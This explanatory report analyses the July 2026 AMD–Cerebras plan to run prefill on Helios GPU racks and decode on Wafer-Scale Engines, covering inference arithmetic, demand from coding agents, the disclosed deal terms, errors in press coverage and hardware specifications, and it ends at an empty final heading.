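# The AMD and Cerebras partnership on low-latency AI inference

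## Why does running a language model call for two kinds of hardware?

On 23 July 2026, the American chip companies AMD and Cerebras Systems announced a joint service for AI inference, the running of a trained AI model to answer requests. AMD designs processors for data centres, personal computers and embedded devices. Its Instinct GPUs, chips that perform many thousands of calculations in parallel, compete with Nvidia's for AI work, and its Helios system joins dozens of them in a single rack. Cerebras makes the Wafer-Scale Engine, one chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, the disc that other companies cut into many chips. It sells computers containing the engine, called CS systems, and rents out access to them through its own cloud. Under the plan AMD (2026) published jointly with Cerebras, Helios racks will process each prompt and Wafer-Scale Engines will generate the answer.

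Sending one request through two different kinds of machine is extra trouble. Cerebras staff write in the abstract of a talk for QCon San Francisco that for years the industry compromised by running everything on the same hardware. Splitting the work makes sense because of how a language model produces text.

### One request, two stages

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are each a word or part of one. Its knowledge is stored in its weights, billions of numbers fixed by training. When a prompt arrives, the model first processes all of its tokens in parallel, a stage called prefill. For each token, the model computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which it needs again when it processes later tokens. The machine stores them in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them.

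In the next phase, decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before it. At every step, the chip must read the model's weights and the whole KV cache from memory again to produce a single token per user. An answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 steps. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, which reduces the reading but doesn't eliminate it.

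Ma and Patterson (2026) point out in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that prefill closely resembles training, but decode does not. Training shaped the design of today's GPUs and Google's rival TPU chips, and Ma and Patterson knew of none designed only for language-model inference.

### Fetching against calculating

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, a short conversation on one device. The time for one decode step is

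max(pN ÷ B, 2Nb ÷ C)

Here N is the number of weights, p the number of bytes per weight, B the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, b the number of users sharing the step, and C the number of arithmetic operations the chip can do per second. The first term is the time to fetch the weights. The second is the time to calculate with them, at one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token. Fetching and calculating overlap, so the step takes as long as the slower of the two. The same comparison works for prefill if b is the number of prompt tokens instead of users.

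The times below are for a model with 70 billion one-byte weights, running on a machine that fetches 6.7 terabytes and performs 3.96 quadrillion operations per second. *How fast can an LLM go?* gives these hardware figures. The times leave out the KV cache for now.

| Task | Tokens that share one fetch | Fetching the weights | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, one user | 1 | 10.4 ms | 0.035 ms |
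| Decode, 64 users | 64 | 10.4 ms | 2.3 ms |
| Prefill, 1,000-token prompt | 1,000 | 10.4 ms | 35 ms |
| Prefill, 10,000-token prompt | 10,000 | 10.4 ms | 354 ms |

The chip spends as much time on arithmetic as on fetching weights from memory when it uses each fetched weight for about 295 tokens. In prefill, it uses each fetched weight for thousands of prompt tokens, so arithmetic limits the speed. In decode, it uses each fetched weight for only one token per user, and with a single user the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Faster memory would therefore not speed up prefill for a long prompt, nor would more arithmetic units speed up decode for a single user.

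The pattern holds in less idealised cases. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) examines decode for 64 users on Nvidia's H20, a GPU with little arithmetic capacity relative to its bandwidth. It finds that when decode uses 80% of the memory bandwidth, it uses only 12% of the arithmetic capacity, and attributes this to the workload rather than a fault in the chip. Extreme workloads can be exceptions. Modelling in *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for specialised prefill and decode chips, shows that processing very short prompts, of about 64 tokens, also depends on bandwidth. Very long prompts strain memory too, and very large groups of users push decode towards the arithmetic limit.

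### Batching, and what it costs the user

Batching serves these large groups of users in one pass, so that they share each reading of the weights. It is the standard remedy for idle arithmetic units. *Inference Arithmetic* works through a batch of 64 users on a machine with the same bandwidth. The weights take up 69.3 GB and the users' KV caches 16.1 GB in total. Reading both takes 12.75 ms, so each user gets about 78 tokens per second. A user alone on the machine would get about 96, so batching slows each user by less than a fifth while raising the machine's total output roughly fiftyfold. Including the time for prefill, the total is 4,255 tokens per second. Real systems reach 20 to 50% of such theoretical peaks.

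The KV cache limits the benefit of batching, even below the break-even point. As imec's *What is your GPU* explains, users can share the weights but each needs a separate cache, and in long conversations the caches make up most of the data read. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate the sizes for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta whose weights take up 140 GB at two bytes each. One user's cache takes up 1.3 GB at 4,000 tokens of context and 42.9 GB at 128,000. At the longer length, four users' caches need more memory than the model's weights. Some newer models compress the cache by about a factor of ten, so it takes more users or longer contexts for the caches to outgrow the weights.

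An operator therefore has to trade speed against throughput. Speed, which engineers also call interactivity, is the number of tokens per second that one user receives. Throughput is the number of tokens per second that the system delivers to all its users together, and it largely determines what a token costs to produce. On a chart with speed on the horizontal axis and throughput on the vertical axis, a GPU system's curve starts high on the left, where batches are large, and falls towards the right as batches shrink.

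A GPU's total throughput falls steeply as the speed for each user rises. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026), written for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, reports one measured configuration in which raising speed about tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens per second, cut each GPU's throughput about thirtyfold, from about 5,900 to 200. It compares the high-throughput end of this curve to a bus and the high-speed end to a race car.

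Limited bandwidth is only part of the reason GPUs do badly at the right-hand end. Shan and colleagues calculate that a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs has enough bandwidth to give a single user of the GLM-5 model about 3,000 tokens per second. In practice, GPUs come nowhere near that. A GPU runs a model as thousands of small programs, one after another, and starting and synchronising them adds delays that only a large batch can hide. The delay before memory responds has also not improved from one generation to the next, though bandwidth has doubled or tripled each time. Software can recover some of the lost speed. TileRT, a decoding engine that fuses the small programs into one, reached 340 tokens per second on eight B200s with prompts of 8,000 tokens, serving one user at a time. The best conventional result was 181 tokens per second.

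### Two kinds of memory

A machine's position on the curve depends heavily on where it keeps the weights and the cache. GPUs keep them in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. A current GPU has about eight stacks, which together hold hundreds of gigabytes, and a rack of GPUs can pool its memory to hold a very large model and many users' caches. Ma and Patterson found that the price of HBM rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, while ordinary memory became cheaper over a similar period.

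The alternative is SRAM, memory on the processor chip itself. Data in SRAM travels almost no distance, so access is very fast and uses less energy. Patel and Singh give a figure of 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching 64 bits from memory off the chip, compared with a few picojoules for a calculation. These figures describe an older manufacturing process, but Patel and Singh add that the gap has not closed in proportion since. However, SRAM takes up silicon that could otherwise hold arithmetic units, and it costs far more per bit than HBM. Most large processors have only some hundreds of megabytes of it. Even Cerebras's wafer-sized chip, the WSE-3, holds only 44 GB, compared with 288 GB of HBM beside a single current GPU, although the WSE-3's memory has thousands of times the bandwidth.

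Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026), in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, also for SemiAnalysis, write that SRAM provides more bandwidth and quicker responses but less capacity, and therefore less total throughput per chip, per watt and per dollar. Andrew Feldman, Cerebras's chief executive, described much the same tradeoff to investors in August 2026, in the call that Zhitong Finance reproduces in *Cerebras Systems (CBRS.US) Q2 Conference Call*. He said that GPUs reach high throughput only at low speed and lose it quickly when an operator asks for even moderate speed, while Cerebras machines are very fast with moderate throughput. On the chart, GPUs are at the upper left and SRAM machines are at the far right, at speeds of a thousand tokens per second or more, which HBM machines do not reach.

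Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, are more skeptical of on-chip memory. They argue that language models soon outgrew what SRAM could hold, and that both Cerebras and Groq, another maker of SRAM chips, later had to add external memory. This is a serious objection to using an SRAM machine for everything, but a weaker one to using it only for decode. Prefill benefits little from fast memory, and running it on a wafer would take up time on the scarcest and most expensive memory in the data center. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (2026) describes a different problem with GPUs, which leave their costly memory underused during prefill and their arithmetic units underused during decode.

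Disaggregated inference means running the two stages on separate machines and passing the KV cache from one to the other. It is already common in data centres, according to *HyPAIC* (2026), and it helps even when both machines are of the same type. Cerebras' *The GPU Is Being Split in Half* (2026) compares running both stages on one machine to a kitchen with one chef, where every large new order to prepare holds up the dishes already on the stove. Using a different type of chip for each stage makes most sense for customers who want the right-hand end of the curve.

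### Why agents make speed worth paying for

A person reading a chatbot's answer gains little once the text appears faster than they can read it, but a coding agent isn't limited by reading speed. A coding agent is a program that carries out a programming task by calling a language model repeatedly. The model requests a tool, such as a command that runs the tests, and the agent adds the tool's output to the prompt and calls the model again. Each call depends on the result of the last, so the delays add up. If a task takes 50 successive calls, each with 1,000 tokens of output, generating them takes 500 seconds at 100 tokens per second and 50 seconds at 1,000 tokens per second.

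Records of real use suggest that this task is heavy but not extraordinary. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, between September 2025 and June 2026. A request led to 8.8 model calls on average, and one request in a hundred led to more than 86. The median call produced 214 tokens of output, and the 1,000 in the example is near the top tenth. The speeds in the example are also higher than typical. The median was about 47 tokens per second for Claude and 34 for Codex, counting the wait for the first token.

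Decode is also only part of the delay. In the same records, the model's work took 41% of the response time and the tools took nearly all the rest. A model ten times faster would have cut the average request from 4.3 minutes to about 2.7. A few very slow tools distort that average. The median request took 38 seconds, and at the median the tools took less than half a second, so a faster model would save a much larger share of the time. Zhu and colleagues estimate the wait before the first token at 3.1 seconds per call for Codex. Over 50 calls that adds 155 seconds, which reduces the speed advantage in the worked example from tenfold to about threefold. Some of that wait is prefill, so speeding up decode alone leaves a good deal of the delay in place.

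The prompts are long, too. The median call in these records read about 119,000 tokens of earlier context from the cache and added 875 new ones. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026), which uses another record of agents at work, reports 260 tokens read from the cache for each token generated. Decoding with so much context requires both high memory bandwidth and large capacity, and SRAM has plenty of bandwidth but limited capacity.

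Tiwari, Peter and colleagues (2026), in *CacheWise*, found that, at the median, completed tool calls triggered 20 times as many model calls as users did. They argue that the time to complete a whole session matters more than the delay on any one call. Some customers already pay for faster sessions. Anthropic sold a fast mode of its Claude Opus 4.6 model at six times the normal price for two and a half times the speed, and Xie and colleagues report that it accounted for 80% of SemiAnalysis's spending on AI in April 2026. Many SemiAnalysis engineers declined to move to the next version because it had no fast mode. SemiAnalysis is only one customer, and an unusually keen one, but it was spending its own money. By May the fast mode was less than twice as fast as the normal one, and Xie and colleagues were calling it an increasingly poor deal.

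Stratechery expects the premium for speed to fade, at least for coding. It argues that speed matters while someone is waiting, but that the larger market will be agents that work with no human involved, and these need plentiful, cheap memory more than fast tokens. For now, though, half the requests in Zhu and colleagues' records came back within 38 seconds, when the developer is probably still looking at the screen.

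## What did AMD and Cerebras agree in July 2026?

AMD and Cerebras announced their plan on 23 July 2026 at Advancing AI, the event where AMD also launched the Helios rack. In their joint press release (AMD, 2026), they call the arrangement a "technical partnership" and describe a product and where it will run first. They expect the product to produce up to five times more tokens per second per watt. They give no business terms, but some came out on 12 August, when analysts questioned Andrew Feldman on Cerebras's results call.

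### The division of work

The companies plan a single workflow in which Helios handles prefill and the Wafer-Scale Engine handles decode. Helios will handle prefill even for prompts that fill a large context window, the span of text a model can take into account at once.

AMD and Cerebras aim the joint product only at inference that needs very low latency, or very short delays. They present Helios as the foundation for work that needs high throughput or a balance of throughput and speed. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, likewise described Helios as suited to the broadest range of inference and Cerebras as a way to reach the applications most sensitive to delay. AMD is using Cerebras to extend its reach into faster inference, and it still wants to sell Helios alone for the rest.

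The intended uses are mostly ones where a person or another program is waiting for the answer. The companies list coding, live agents and real-time copilots, which are assistants that make suggestions while someone works. They also mention robotics and scientific discovery, without an example of either. SiliconANGLE's *Disaggregated AI inference with Cerebras and AMD* (2026) reports an interview six days later in which Julie Choi, Cerebras's chief marketing officer, said she saw the most demand in coding by agents, real-time voice, and multimodal generation, which means producing images or sound as well as text. Coding is on both lists, and it is the use for which some customers were already paying extra for speed.

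### Where and when

Cerebras plans to install Helios systems in its own data centres. Customers would get the joint service first through Cerebras Cloud, in the second half of 2026. The word "initially" in the release suggests that other outlets will follow, but the companies named none. Choi told SiliconANGLE that the racks would arrive and the two companies would start selling the product together before the end of the year.

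In its second-quarter results in August, Cerebras (2026) narrowed the date, reporting that it had "stood up" disaggregated inference with AMD and would have it in production in the fourth quarter. "Stood up" makes the system sound further along than it was. On the call the same day, Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley asked how close the technology was to commercial use, and Feldman replied that Cerebras was running disaggregated inference with GPUs in its laboratory. He didn't say which GPUs. Talpade reported in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (2026) that by 17 November Cerebras had a version in production with AMD Instinct GPUs and its own CS-3 systems.

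### Who pays whom

The only account of the commercial terms is what Feldman told analysts on that call. The call was in English, but Zhitong Finance's transcript is a machine translation from Chinese, so its exact wording isn't very reliable. At least one number is wrong. In the translation, Feldman expects revenue to "more than double" in 2027, but Cerebras wrote "more than triple" in its own release that day. The error probably arose because Chinese describes a tripling as growth of two times.

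Kyle Bleustein of Barclays wanted to confirm that Cerebras buys Helios racks and installs them in its own cloud. He then asked whether Cerebras keeps all the revenue from customers or shares some with AMD. Feldman replied only that the first part of the question was right. He seems to have meant that Cerebras buys the racks, runs them and keeps the revenue.

Feldman's answer makes it more certain that Cerebras will buy the racks than that it will keep all the revenue. Quinn Bolton of Needham assumed in his next question that Cerebras would buy them, and Feldman didn't correct him. Whether Cerebras keeps all the revenue depends on how much of Bleustein's question "the first part" covered, and the text is a translation. Nothing else Feldman said on the call suggests a revenue share, though.

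On these terms AMD is a supplier that earns money when it sells a rack, whether or not Cerebras finds customers to use it. Cerebras takes the risk that demand falls short and keeps the gain if customers pay well for the service. Under Cerebras's agreement with Amazon, by contrast, the combined machines will stand in Amazon's data centres, and customers will reach them through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models.

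Buying racks from another chip company is also a change for Cerebras. Robert Komin, its chief financial officer, told the same analysts that Cerebras spends less per megawatt of data centre than most AI cloud companies, partly because it mainly installs its own hardware and so doesn't pay another manufacturer's profit margin. It will presumably pay AMD's margin on every Helios rack. Cerebras also advertises that its machines don't need HBM, a type of memory in short supply, but AMD's GPUs do, so part of the joint service will depend on it. The racks can still be worth their price if they raise the output of the machines behind them.

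Feldman also said that the joint product already had buyers. He was answering Joshua Buchalter of TD Cowen, who had asked how the companies would bring it to market and when revenue would start. Feldman didn't name the buyers or say how much they had committed to spend. It isn't clear whether they would rent the service from Cerebras Cloud or install both kinds of machine themselves. He left further details of the arrangement with AMD for later.

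Bolton asked whether Cerebras would earn additional revenue if it used Helios racks to serve OpenAI, its largest customer, under their existing contract. Feldman replied in general terms that a system with more throughput at the same speed can earn more, but he declined to discuss the OpenAI contract. His answer leaves open whether OpenAI's requests will go through Helios at all, and who would benefit from the lower cost per token if they did.

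### What the companies left out

The largest gap in the disclosures is the size of the deal. Neither company gave a price or a number of racks in the July announcements, and Feldman gave neither on the August call. AMD gave more detail about other customers. *AAI 2026* (2026), AMD's main press release from the event, reports a "strategic partnership" with Anthropic to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of Helios racks. OpenAI expects to bring its first Helios systems online in the fourth quarter, according to the same release. For Cerebras, the release describes only a collaboration on a combined product, with no quantity or date.

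The size of Cerebras's data centres sets a rough upper limit on how many AMD racks it can install in its own cloud. In August Cerebras had a little over 600 megawatts of capacity running or under contract for delivery by the end of 2027. That is roughly a third of Anthropic's maximum, and Cerebras needs much of it for its own machines, so its order for its own cloud over that period is likely to be far smaller than Anthropic's. AMD could sell more racks if other operators install the combined system, but those sales would come under separate contracts whose terms are also unknown.

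The companies did not say whether the partnership is exclusive, but Cerebras seems free to work with others. It already had the agreement with Amazon, which uses Amazon's Trainium chips for prefill, and Feldman told analysts the approach should work with any GPU. When Moore asked how AMD's and Amazon's chips compared with the Nvidia GPUs that operators already own, Feldman said Cerebras had not yet tried Nvidia's. By November Cerebras was offering its decode systems to data-centre operators who, Talpade writes, can choose their own prefill accelerators.

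There is less evidence about AMD's plans. Buchalter noted that AMD had recently bought a company that makes inference hardware, and asked how that fitted with the partnership. Feldman praised the start-up's research but said that hardware start-ups take a long time to deliver a finished product after being acquired. He doubted that its first product would be used for data-centre inference. This is a partner's guess about AMD's plans, and it is convenient for Cerebras because a fast decode chip from AMD would compete with the Wafer-Scale Engine.

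The companies did not publish a list of supported models. The only model mentioned in the joint release is Kimi 2.6, which has a trillion weights. It appears in a footnote as the basis for the performance estimate, but this does not commit the companies to offering it. Cerebras said its cloud was already running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 750 tokens per second, but did not say whether that model would move to the joint service. A model that runs well on Cerebras systems alone is not automatically ready for the combined system, because each model needs working software on both kinds of machine.

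The companies also didn't mention any exchange of shares or warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. But in February, Cerebras (2026) had listed AMD among the investors in a $1 billion funding round, led by Tiger Global, that valued the company at about $23 billion. It didn't give the size of AMD's share. AMD therefore had a reason to want Cerebras to succeed beyond any racks AMD might sell, but the companies didn't mention the investment in their joint release.

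In other deals, Cerebras has granted warrants to companies that buy from it. At the end of June it carried about $1.13 billion of these customer warrants on its balance sheet, up from about $150 million six months earlier. Cerebras is the buyer in the AMD deal, so if the deal includes warrants, AMD might have granted them to Cerebras. The June figure predates the announcement, so we can't tell from it whether the deal includes any.

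### Errors in the coverage

Some press reports got the division of work wrong. Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Cerebras partner on low-latency, high-throughput AI inference* pairs the Wafer-Scale Engine with AMD's EPYC processors in its headline. EPYC chips are CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run a server. A Helios rack contains 18 of them and 72 Instinct GPUs. The GPUs do the prefill, and the CPUs keep the GPUs supplied with data. The joint release doesn't mention EPYC, and it names the Instinct GPUs as the source of the throughput.

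The opening paragraph of the same Tom's Hardware article credits AMD's chips with low latency and Cerebras's with high throughput, which is the reverse of what the companies claimed. The article describes the roles correctly further down.

ITPro's *AMD partners with Cerebras for ultra-low latency AI infrastructure* gets the roles right but reports that high-volume workloads prioritise "code generation", where the companies had written "token generation". The change matters because the companies had put coding in the other group, uses that need fast responses.

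The July figure of five times more tokens per second per watt was a modelled estimate that compared Helios plus the Wafer-Scale Engine against the Wafer-Scale Engine alone. SiliconANGLE reports that the combination "delivers" this gain over "existing solutions", which a reader could easily take to mean Nvidia's GPUs.

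## What can a Helios rack and a wafer-scale engine each do?

Based on the companies' published specifications, a Helios rack has about 700 times as much memory as a CS-3, the Cerebras computer that contains one wafer-scale engine. The CS-3 reads its memory about 13 times as fast as the Helios rack does.

### The Helios rack

A Helios rack connects 72 of AMD's Instinct MI455X GPUs, four to a tray, in a liquid-cooled cabinet that takes up nearly twice the space of Nvidia's competing NVL72 rack, according to ABI Research (2026). AMD supplies the design and the chips, and server makers such as HPE and Lenovo build the racks.

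AMD lists 432 GB of HBM for each GPU, in twelve stacks, with a bandwidth of 23.3 terabytes per second. The whole rack has 31 TB of memory and a bandwidth of about 1.7 petabytes (1,700 terabytes) per second. AMD raised the bandwidth during development, to about 21% above the original plan according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive* (2026). The questions and answers on AMD's *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure* page still give the old figure of 19.6 terabytes per second per GPU.

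In its launch announcement, AMD (2026) gives the Helios rack a headline speed of 2.9 exaflops, or 2.9 billion billion operations per second. That figure is for FP4, a format that stores each number in 4 bits. The rack is slower with more precise formats. It reaches 1.4 exaflops with 8-bit numbers, and AMD's figures for a single GPU imply about 0.36 exaflops with 16-bit numbers.

Within the rack, each GPU can exchange 3.6 terabytes per second with the others, counting both directions, for a total of 260 terabytes per second across the rack. The links use UALink over Ethernet, an open alternative to Nvidia's NVLink, and data passes through only one switch between any two GPUs. AMD describes the memory as a single domain, meaning a GPU can directly read data stored in another GPU's memory. Each GPU connects to other machines through up to three network links of 800 gigabits per second, which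 together provide a sixth of its bandwidth inside the rack.

AMD's brochure for Helios doesn't include the rack's power use. AMD and Schneider Electric, a maker of power and cooling equipment, developed a data-centre blueprint for Helios that supports racks of up to 246 kilowatts, according to ABI Research. This is the most a building has to supply to each rack, so a rack may draw less in use.

### The wafer and the computers around it

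The WSE-3 is a square of silicon about 21.5 centimetres on each side, with four trillion transistors and 900,000 small processor cores. TSMC makes it on a 5-nanometre process, which is older than the 2- and 3-nanometre processes used for the MI455X. Its 44 GB of SRAM is spread among the cores, averaging about 49 kilobytes each, and together the cores can read 21.6 petabytes per second from it.

A CS-3 contains one of these wafers. Its external connection carries 1.2 terabits (150 gigabytes) per second, so the wafer can read its own memory 144,000 times as fast as it can receive data from another machine. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) estimates that a CS-3 uses 23 kilowatts, while *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (ServeTheHome, 2026) gives about 27 kilowatts for the wafer.

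Cerebras (2026) unveiled the CS-4 on 18 August, less than a month after the AMD announcement. The CS-4 is a full rack with three wafers, called WSE-3 Turbo, which have the same design as the WSE-3 but run at twice the clock speed. This doubles their arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and external bandwidth. Cerebras made the faster clock possible by moving the power converters to within half a millimetre of the wafer, which lets each wafer receive about twice the power. Each wafer still has 44 GB of memory, because a faster clock does not add memory cells.

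| | Helios rack | CS-3 | CS-4 rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 72 MI455X GPUs | 1 WSE-3 | 3 WSE-3 Turbo |
| Manufacturing process | 2 nm and 3 nm | 5 nm | 5 nm |
| Memory | 31 TB HBM | 44 GB SRAM | 132 GB SRAM |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.7 PB/s | 21.6 PB/s | 129.6 PB/s |
| Peak arithmetic | 2,900 petaflops (FP4) | 125 petaflops (sparse 16-bit) | 750 petaflops (sparse 16-bit) |
| Internal links | 260 TB/s between GPUs | 26.7 PB/s between cores | 160.5 PB/s between cores |
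| Network to other machines | 43 TB/s, both directions | 0.15 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| Power | up to 246 kW | 23 to 27 kW | 125 to 135 kW |

The arithmetic figures in the table are not comparable. Cerebras counts "sparse" operations, which include multiplications that the chip skips because one of the numbers is zero. AMD also publishes a sparse 16-bit figure, which comes to about 727 petaflops over 72 GPUs, close to the CS-4's 750. But AMD's sparse rate is only twice its ordinary rate, while ServeTheHome describes the Cerebras figure as one for highly sparse data. On a model with few zeros, the wafers would probably lose more of their advertised rate than the GPUs.

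Cerebras also claims up to ten times more throughput per watt for the CS-4 than for the CS-3, but the hardware specifications account for a gain of only 2% to 30%. A CS-4 rack has six times the bandwidth and compute of a CS-3 and uses 4.6 to 5.9 times the power. Xie and colleagues also expect a slight efficiency improvement at best. They think the clearer benefit is cost, because a Turbo wafer and its equipment should cost about as much as the older version while producing tokens nearly twice as fast.

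### Fitting a trillion weights into SRAM

The companies based their joint performance estimate on Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The configuration on Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6* page lists one trillion weights in 61 layers, which process each token in turn. In all but one layer, most of the weights belong to 384 "experts", small networks that work side by side. Each token uses eight of these, selected for that token, plus one more that all tokens use. So only 32 billion weights are active for any one token, but the machine has to store all one trillion because the next token may need different experts.

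Moonshot AI releases the weights in a 4-bit format, as AllThings.How's *Kimi K2.6* explains. At half a byte each, a trillion weights take up 500 GB. One wafer holds 44 GB, so the model needs at least 12 wafers:

500 GB ÷ 44 GB = 11.4

Twelve wafers have 528 GB in total, which leaves 28 GB for everything else. Four-bit formats store a scaling factor for each small group of weights, and if these add as much as 6% to the size, the model no longer fits. Splitting the model by layer also leaves little room on each wafer. One layer's experts take about 8.5 GB, so five layers fill 42.4 GB of a wafer and leave 1.6 GB for the rest of their weights and any working data. An operator would probably need 13 wafers or more, even before storing any user's KV cache.

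The caches can take up as much memory as the weights. Xie and colleagues calculated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights and a context window of a million tokens, needs a minimum of about 20 Cerebras systems, and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. Forty systems cost more than $20 million and use about a megawatt. Because the caches need so much memory, they expect OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware with a context window of 256,000 tokens instead of the full million.

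Cerebras runs large models as a pipeline of wafers. Each wafer permanently holds a few consecutive layers, processes the token through them and passes the result to the next wafer. For Kimi, the result is 7,168 numbers, about 14 kilobytes at two bytes each, and takes about a tenth of a microsecond to send. If the weights were stored outside the wafer, reading the 16 GB of active weights for one Kimi token through a CS-3's external connection would take 107 milliseconds, which would limit the speed to about nine tokens per second.

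Two of the 72 GPUs in a Helios rack can hold the whole model, and the full rack has room for about 60 copies, or for one copy and 30 TB of KV caches. Holding the model takes at least 12 CS-3s, which would draw 276 to 324 kilowatts, more than the power limit for an entire Helios rack. With the CS-4, it takes at least four racks, which draw at least 500 kilowatts.

Cerebras plans to ease the shortage with the CS-6, which will stack ordinary memory chips on top of the wafer so that each system can hold more of a model (Cerebras, *Ultrafast Frontier Inference*, 2026). The CS-6 will follow the CS-5, which is due in 2027.

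### How fast could each machine be?

Dividing a machine's memory bandwidth by Kimi's 16 GB of active weights gives an upper limit on decode speed for one user. An MI455X could read 16 GB about 1,460 times per second, and a Helios rack using all 72 GPUs for one user could do so about 105,000 times. A WSE-3 could do so 1.35 million times per second, and a WSE-3 Turbo 2.7 million. Adding wafers doesn't raise the limit for one user, because each token goes through the pipeline one wafer at a time.

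Real speeds are hundreds of times lower than this limit. On a WSE-3, reading the active weights would take only 0.74 microseconds per token, so almost any other delay matters more. Passing data from one CS-3 to the next takes about 5 microseconds. A token that passes through 12 wafers and returns to the first, so the next token can start, spends 60 microseconds in transit. This lowers the limit from 1.35 million tokens per second to about 17,000. On the CS-4, direct links between wafers cut each hop to 2 microseconds and raise the limit to about 42,000.

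There are also delays inside the wafer. It reaches its full bandwidth only when all 900,000 cores read at the same time, but a token uses only nine of the 385 experts in a layer. If each expert is stored in its own area of the wafer, most cores are idle. If the software spreads every expert over the whole wafer, each core holds about 49 of an expert's 44 million weights. It can read them in about a nanosecond, which is less time than a signal takes to cross the wafer. The cores must then combine their partial results before the next step begins, and they repeat this several times in each of the 61 layers.

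GPUs have the same problem on a larger scale, since their partial results must leave the chip and pass through a switch to reach another GPU. Cerebras argues that with small batches this communication can take as long as the calculation itself. Cerebras has an interest in saying so, but Shan and colleagues' tests of Nvidia GPUs support the general point.

Batching lowers the limit further for a model like Kimi, because different users' tokens use different experts and share fewer weights. If 64 users' tokens are routed independently and evenly, they use about 74% of the experts in each layer, and the machine reads about 380 GB per step instead of 16 GB. Even with perfect use of its bandwidth, a Helios rack could then give each user at most about 4,400 tokens per second.

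### Reported speeds

Most of the published speeds for these machines come from the manufacturers or from analysts' estimates. The most relevant one for a large model is Cerebras's August 2026 figure of 750 tokens per second on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI sells this service as Ultrafast mode, and The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* reports that it is roughly 14 times faster than the model's usual speed, which would therefore be about 54 tokens per second. GPUs can go faster than that, since OpenAI presumably runs its ordinary service with large batches to keep costs down.

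Cerebras reports that the CS-4 generates more than 4,400 tokens per second on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and says this is up to 30 times faster than GPU systems. That implies about 147 tokens per second for the GPU systems. Cerebras (2026) credits the speeds in its launch charts jointly to Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, and its own benchmarks. GPT-OSS-120B is small by current standards. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up about 60 GB and fits on two wafers, so its tokens make far fewer hops than Kimi's.

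Xie and colleagues expect about 2,000 tokens per second from the CS-3 on frontier models and nearly 4,000 from the CS-4. They expect Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs to reach a theoretical maximum of 200, and about 100 with a reasonable number of users. Their CS-3 estimate looks high next to the 750 that Cerebras reports for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol probably ran on CS-3s, since the first CS-4s had not yet shipped or were only just shipping. It may be an unusually demanding model, or OpenAI may have given up some speed to serve more users. The 750 figure is better supported for a frontier model in commercial use.

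Cerebras also says the CS-4 can exceed 1,000 tokens per second on models with more than 10 trillion weights, but this is an extrapolation from internal tests. The claim is at least consistent with the hop times. Ten trillion 4-bit weights need 114 wafers, so at 2 microseconds per hop, transit takes 228 of the 1,000 microseconds available for each token at that speed. At the CS-3's 5 microseconds per hop, transit would take more than half the time.

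AMD's launch material gives ratios instead of speeds. AMD says the MI455X delivers 34 times the token throughput of its predecessor, the MI355X, on the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. It bases this on its own measurements and calculations, and doesn't say how many tokens per second either GPU produced or what speed each user received. AMD also claims that Helios has higher throughput than Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack at low, medium and high speeds per user, but it compared its own modelling of Helios with Nvidia's published modelling of Vera Rubin, not test results. None of these figures shows how quickly a Helios rack could generate Kimi's tokens for a single user or process a long prompt.

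### What each machine lacks

The ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth best explains the division of labour. An MI455X can perform about 1,730 FP4 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. A byte holds two 4-bit weights, so the GPU has to use each weight for about 430 tokens to keep its arithmetic units busy. With a model like Kimi, the prompt has to be longer than that because the model spreads the prompt's tokens across hundreds of experts.

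A WSE-3 can perform about six operations for each byte it reads from memory, even by Cerebras's generous count, which assumes sparsity. One or two tokens at a time are enough to keep its compute units busy, so it suits decode with very small batches. Prefill would leave most of its memory bandwidth unused, and Helios can do prefill with cheaper memory.

The systems differ in the same way per kilowatt. At its 246-kilowatt limit, Helios has about 126 GB of memory per kilowatt, while a CS-3 at 23 kilowatts has about 2 GB. The CS-3 can read about 940 terabytes per second per kilowatt, and Helios about 7. The CS-4 has only about 1 GB per kilowatt because Cerebras nearly doubled each wafer's power draw without adding memory.

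If Helios handles prefill, the wafers can spend all their time generating tokens. But they still have to hold all of Kimi's weights and the KV cache of every user whose answer is in progress, so the minimum of 12 wafers does not change. The GPUs' memory could relieve the wafers during decode only with a finer split, in which the GPUs store the caches and do the part of each layer that reads them, while the wafers run the experts. Xie and colleagues consider this one way around the wafer's small memory, and report that Cerebras claims to support it. AMD and Cerebras have so far announced only the split between prefill and decode.

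## How does a request pass from the Helios rack to the wafer-scale engine?

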